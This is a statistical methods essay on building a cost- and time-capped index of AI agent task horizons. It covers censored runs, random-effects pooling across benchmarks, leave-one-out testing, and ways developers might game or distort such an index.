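An evaluator can infer a finished attempt's result at every value of r. An attempt that passed at $12 would fail under any smaller cap and pass under any larger one. An attempt that ended with a wrong answer or with the agent giving up fails at every cap. Llama 4 Maverick met none of eight objectives and cost almost nothing, so *GateTruth* suggests that it gave up early.

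If the evaluator stopped a run on the two-hour task at a $10 limit, before the model answered, the run is a failure at r = 1/32, where the cap is $9.38. At r = 1/16 the cap is $18.75, so the model could have spent another $8.75, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. They treat the remaining patients as censored, meaning the outcome is known only up to a certain time. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies this approach to language models, with tokens in place of time. At any budget, a response is correct, incorrect or unfinished. In one example, a small Qwen model answered the same number-theory question correctly after 1,478 tokens in one run and incorrectly after 3,032 in another. A third run reached the 4,096-token limit before the model finished.

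The same reasoning applies to dollars. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at two-hour tasks. By $10, six have passed, four have ended in wrong answers and ten are still running. The evaluator stops five of those ten at $10 and lets the other five continue to the $18.75 cap, and two of them pass.

| How the evaluator treats the five stopped attempts | Success rate at r = 1/16 |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40% |
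| Leaves them out | 53% |
| As likely to pass as the five that continued | 50% |

The 50% estimate is the 30% of runs that passed by $10 plus two-fifths of the 50% still running. It is the best of the three estimates if the evaluator chose which runs to stop without considering how they were going. If the evaluator stopped the runs that looked hopeless, the true rate would be lower.

If a $10 limit had stopped all ten unfinished runs, the success rate at r = 1/16 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the ten would have passed, to 80%, if all of them would have. The evaluator should then publish that range or leave out the result for that cap. Jiang and colleagues similarly make predictions only up to the limit of their data. They tested the method on competition mathematics, so it still needs testing on agents that use tools.

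*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the model's horizon curve, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, can't be used to fill the gap. The same curve can arise whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task, because the curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow any single task from start to finish.

### Combining the benchmarks

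Attempts must be comparable before anyone can pool them. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores can't be compared with published scores for the same benchmarks, because they used subsets of the tasks and larger budgets. An index would need one rule for how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets.

For one model at one value of r, the evaluator can then fit METR's usual curve with an offset for each benchmark:

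P(success within the cap) = logistic(b_k × (log2 H(r) + d_k − log2 t))

Here t is the human time and b_k is the slope for benchmark k. The offset d_k is the number of doublings by which the model's horizon on that benchmark differs from its overall horizon. If the overall horizon is 40 minutes and the offset is −3, the model's horizon on that benchmark is 5 minutes. The offsets must average zero, because otherwise the fit could raise the overall horizon and lower every offset by the same amount without changing any prediction. Multiple-choice benchmarks also need a term for lucky guesses, and METR included such a term in its comparison of domains.

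All the models can share one slope on each benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian compared a shared slope with a separate slope for each model on METR's tasks, and the shared slope predicted unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. The slope should differ between benchmarks, since human time predicts success much better on some than on others.

The evaluator should estimate the error in each horizon by repeatedly resampling whole families of related tasks, because resampling individual attempts would make the results look too precise. Zhao points out that runs launched together may share a server fault or produce nearly identical output.

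The simplest way to combine the benchmarks is to estimate a horizon for each and average the logarithms. Suppose a model's horizons at r = 1/16 are 256 minutes on software tasks, 64 minutes on data analysis and 4 minutes on computer use, each with a standard error of half a doubling. The base-2 logarithms are 8, 6 and 2, and their mean is 5.33, which corresponds to about 40 minutes.

The error of that mean depends on whether the evaluator assumes that all three benchmarks measure the same underlying horizon. That assumption doesn't fit these results, because horizons of 4 and 256 minutes are six doublings apart, far too much for errors of half a doubling to explain. If it did hold, the standard error would be 0.5/√3, or 0.29 doublings, and the result would be 40 minutes with a range of 33 to 49.

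Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine trials, allows the true value to differ from study to study. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses it to pool behaviour patterns across 126 configurations of software agents. Each benchmark gets this weight:

weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the benchmark's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true horizons across benchmarks, both in doublings. In the example, the three logarithms have a variance of 9.33. Subtracting the 0.25 that comes from measurement error leaves τ² = 9.08, so τ is about 3 doublings.

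| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean horizon | 2^5.33 | 40 minutes |
| Standard error of the mean | √(9.33 / 3) | 1.76 doublings |
| Standard deviation for a new benchmark | √(9.08 + 9.33 / 3) | 3.49 doublings |
| Range of one standard deviation for a new benchmark | 2^(5.33 ± 3.49) | roughly 4 to 450 minutes |

The last row applies to a buyer whose work doesn't match any of the three benchmarks. Even that range is too narrow, because three benchmarks are too few to estimate τ well. With the usual correction for so few benchmarks, a 95% range would extend at least 15 doublings in each direction, a factor of more than 30,000.

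Adding tasks to the three benchmarks would hardly reduce the standard error of the mean, because nearly all of it comes from differences between the benchmarks. Even if the evaluator could measure each horizon perfectly, the standard error would fall only from 1.76 doublings to 1.74. Reducing it to half a doubling would take about 37 benchmarks with the same spread.

Reports of meta-analyses often include I², the share of the variation that measurement error can't explain. It is 97% in the example. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* notes that a high I² can mean either that the studies contradict each other or that they broadly agree and were measured very precisely. Horizons of 49, 42 and 32 minutes with standard errors of a twentieth of a doubling would also give an I² of 97%, though a buyer could treat them as the same. Publishing τ itself is more useful.

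The forty-minute figure is also an average over whatever benchmarks researchers happened to build. The average would be more meaningful if each kind of work were weighted by its share of employment or spending. Krsteski and colleagues have coded all 11,891 tasks in their corpus by occupation and industry, which makes such weights possible. However, weighting can't represent occupations that no benchmark covers.

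### When to withhold the single number

The 40-minute average in the example describes none of the three benchmarks and predicts little about a fourth, so the evaluator should publish the three horizons instead. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, which suggests that this problem will be common for indexes that cover many occupations.

An evaluator could decide before seeing the results to withhold the overall figure in any of these cases:

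- the range for a new benchmark extends more than two doublings in either direction;
- the horizon lies outside the range of task lengths on most of the benchmarks;
- human time barely predicts success on several of them;
- evaluators stopped so many attempts below the cap that the result depends on how those attempts are treated.

The limit of two doublings is a matter of judgement. It would let a published horizon of 40 minutes mean anything from 10 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, which is already a wide range for someone planning work.

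Horizons outside the tested lengths are a practical problem, and METR says many of the horizons in its comparison of domains were of this kind. Such a horizon can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a model solves 60% of one-hour tasks and 55% of two-hour tasks, the longest in the benchmark. The fitted curve falls so slowly that the horizon is about 3.9 hours. If a higher cap then raises success on the one-hour tasks to 90% and changes nothing else, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon drops to 2.1 hours.

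Nguyen and Fithian offer a broader checklist for any measure of this kind. It covers whether the tasks represent real work, whether one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe the results, whether human time means the same thing on every task, whether it predicts difficulty, and whether it does so equally well at every length. Human time would not mean the same thing across a benchmark of office work timed with junior staff and a cyber benchmark timed with experts, even if both fitted the curve well.

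It may still be possible to compare models when the overall figure isn't useful. Suppose an older model has horizons of 64, 16 and 1 minutes on three benchmarks, and the newer one has 256, 64 and 4. The newer model's horizon is four times as long on each, so the evaluator can report a fourfold improvement at r = 1/16 with some confidence. The differences between benchmarks cancel out because they affect both models equally. If the newer model had improved 16-fold on software and not at all on computer use, a single ratio would hide the uneven improvement.

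### A separate horizon for elapsed time

The matching measure for time is T(q), the length of task, measured in human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing when it may take at most a fraction q of the human's time. For a two-hour task, q = 1/4 gives the model 30 minutes. The calculation is the same as for H(r), with elapsed time in place of cost.

A cost cap can't replace a time cap. If the model that passed the two-hour task for $12 took 40 minutes, it would meet the cost cap at r = 1/16 but exceed the time cap at q = 1/4.

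The ranking of models can also change with the time allowed. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave 15 agents one hour for each of its scientific programming tasks. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Fable moved ahead after about 31 minutes.

| Model | Solved within an hour | Mean cost | Mean time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 67.1% | $7.90 | 16.8 minutes | 85,700 |
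| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | $3.56 | 9.4 minutes | 13,900 |

Here Astra was both faster and cheaper, so caps on cost and time would favour the same model. Across all 15 agents, however, those that took longer were slightly less successful on average, so running longer often brought no benefit. Like the limits in *CheckerBench*, these curves come from cutting off finished runs, and no agent was told that it might have only ten minutes.

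An evaluator can't update elapsed times from a price list, so T(q) applies only to the service and dates measured. *CheckerBench* excludes time spent queueing for the model and for computing resources, but T(q) should include it if it is meant for users with deadlines.

Human time also needs a definition. Benchmarks record working time, but a person who works eight hours a day needs five days for a 40-hour task. An agent that runs continuously for 40 hours finishes in less than two days, but it gets no credit for speed at q = 1/2 because it takes as many hours as the human works. T(q) should use calendar time if the question is when the work will be ready.

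For someone with limits on both money and time, an attempt counts as a success only if it stays within both caps. The result is a table of horizons by r and q instead of a single row, and the evaluator can calculate it from the same logs.

### How a combined index could mislead

Developers usually choose which results to publish. If the model in the pooling example had no published result for computer use, its mean horizon would be 128 minutes instead of 40, and the spread between benchmarks would look much smaller. A database such as Every Eval Ever can collect only published results. The index therefore needs a list of benchmarks fixed in advance, and a model with missing results should have no overall figure until someone runs the missing evaluations. This can be affordable, since Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 to run five models on six benchmarks for which public results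 were scarce.

Similar benchmarks can distort this index, as they can Epoch AI's. Suppose a second software benchmark, almost a copy of the first, also gives a horizon of 256 minutes. The mean rises from 40 minutes to 64 and its standard error falls from 1.76 doublings to 1.41, although the new benchmark adds almost no information. Averaging within each kind of work before averaging across them brings the mean back to 40. As a compromise, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 100 tasks counts ten times as much as a family of one.

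Missing human times also limit which benchmarks the index can include. Short tasks with clear answers are easier to time people on, so an index limited to measured times will leave out much of the long, open-ended work that buyers care about. Estimated times would allow that work to be included, but they are less reliable. The evaluator can publish the index with and without the estimates, and if the two versions differ by more than about a factor of two, readers should treat the estimates as the main source of uncertainty.

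Price cuts raise H(r) even if the model stays the same. Keeping one version of H(r) at each model's release-date prices and another at current prices separates the effect of price cuts from improvements in the models. The current-price version may need new runs, because a price cut lets the model use more tokens under the same spending cap than the original runs allowed.

A model that has seen the tasks in training may solve them quickly from memory, which makes it look both capable and cheap. A low cost cap could increase the effect of contamination, because remembered answers are among the few that cost almost nothing. The evaluator can check for this by comparing a model's horizon on tasks published before its training with its horizon on newly written tasks of the same kind. If the horizon on the old tasks is four times as long, memory is a likely explanation, although the new tasks may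 be harder.

### What developers would have reason to improve

If an index becomes well known, developers will work to raise it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a game between someone who chooses the weights of a benchmark and a developer who decides where to spend effort. For a single test item, they find that the best weight is:

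weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Value is what society gains from progress on the item, and improvability is how much progress a given effort brings. A cautious developer is less willing to work on a noisy item, because the effort may not show up in the score. Such an item therefore gets less weight than its value alone would justify.

When Haupt and colleagues applied the idea to a set of older question-and-answer tests, training the model on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve about half the items. Increasing the model's initial training was the cheapest way for only 14%. Equal weights would therefore push developers towards training on worked examples. The estimates come from small open models and measure value by workers' preferences, so they are more useful for showing how such an audit works than for deciding which tests matter.

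The horizon index has a similar weakness, because an average of logarithms rises by the same amount whichever benchmark's horizon doubles. In the pooling example, going from 4 minutes to 8 on computer use raises the overall figure as much as going from 256 to 512 on software. If the computer-use tasks have a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's tasks, a developer could raise the computer-use horizon from 4 minutes to 30 with little real progress, and the overall figure would rise from 40 minutes to 79.

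A developer could exploit the cap by tuning a model to answer just before the limit at r = 1/16, or by cutting its prices on the day the evaluator copies the price list. Publishing several caps makes the tuning less useful, and checking prices at intervals makes a temporary discount easier to spot. Neither measure would stop a developer from selling tokens at a loss for months, though buyers would benefit from the low price.

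### Testing the index before relying on it

The most direct test of an overall horizon is to calculate it from all but one benchmark and use it to predict the result on the one left out. The pooling example fails this test badly.

| Benchmark left out | Actual horizon | Predicted from the other two | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 256 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 times too short |
| Data analysis | 64 minutes | 32 minutes | 2 times too short |
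| Computer use | 4 minutes | 128 minutes | 32 times too long |

An easier version of the test is to predict how a new model will do on a benchmark that older models have already taken. If earlier models' computer-use horizons were always 1/64 as long as their software horizons, a new model with a software horizon of 256 minutes should have a computer-use horizon of about 4 minutes. An index that passed this test but failed the harder one would be useful for comparing models on familiar work, but a company could not use it to predict what a model can do in a new field.

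The evaluator also needs to check individual predictions. If the fitted curve gives a set of attempts a 70% chance of success within the cap, about 70% of them should succeed. Nguyen and Fithian divide METR's 79 task families into five groups and predict each group from the other four, so that nearly identical tasks don't appear in both the fitting data and the test data. An evaluator could test an index the same way at each value of r. The index should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming that each model will match its average success rate on the benchmark.

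An evaluator can test a method for handling stopped attempts by simulating the stops. This means taking runs that went to a high limit, hiding everything after a lower one, estimating the success rate at the high limit, and comparing that estimate with the hidden results to measure the error. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) warns that the choice of where to stop a run affects future predictions as well as the current cost, because each run cut short leaves less information for the next estimate. It is therefore worth letting a random share of the attempts continue to the highest limit, even when most stop earlier.
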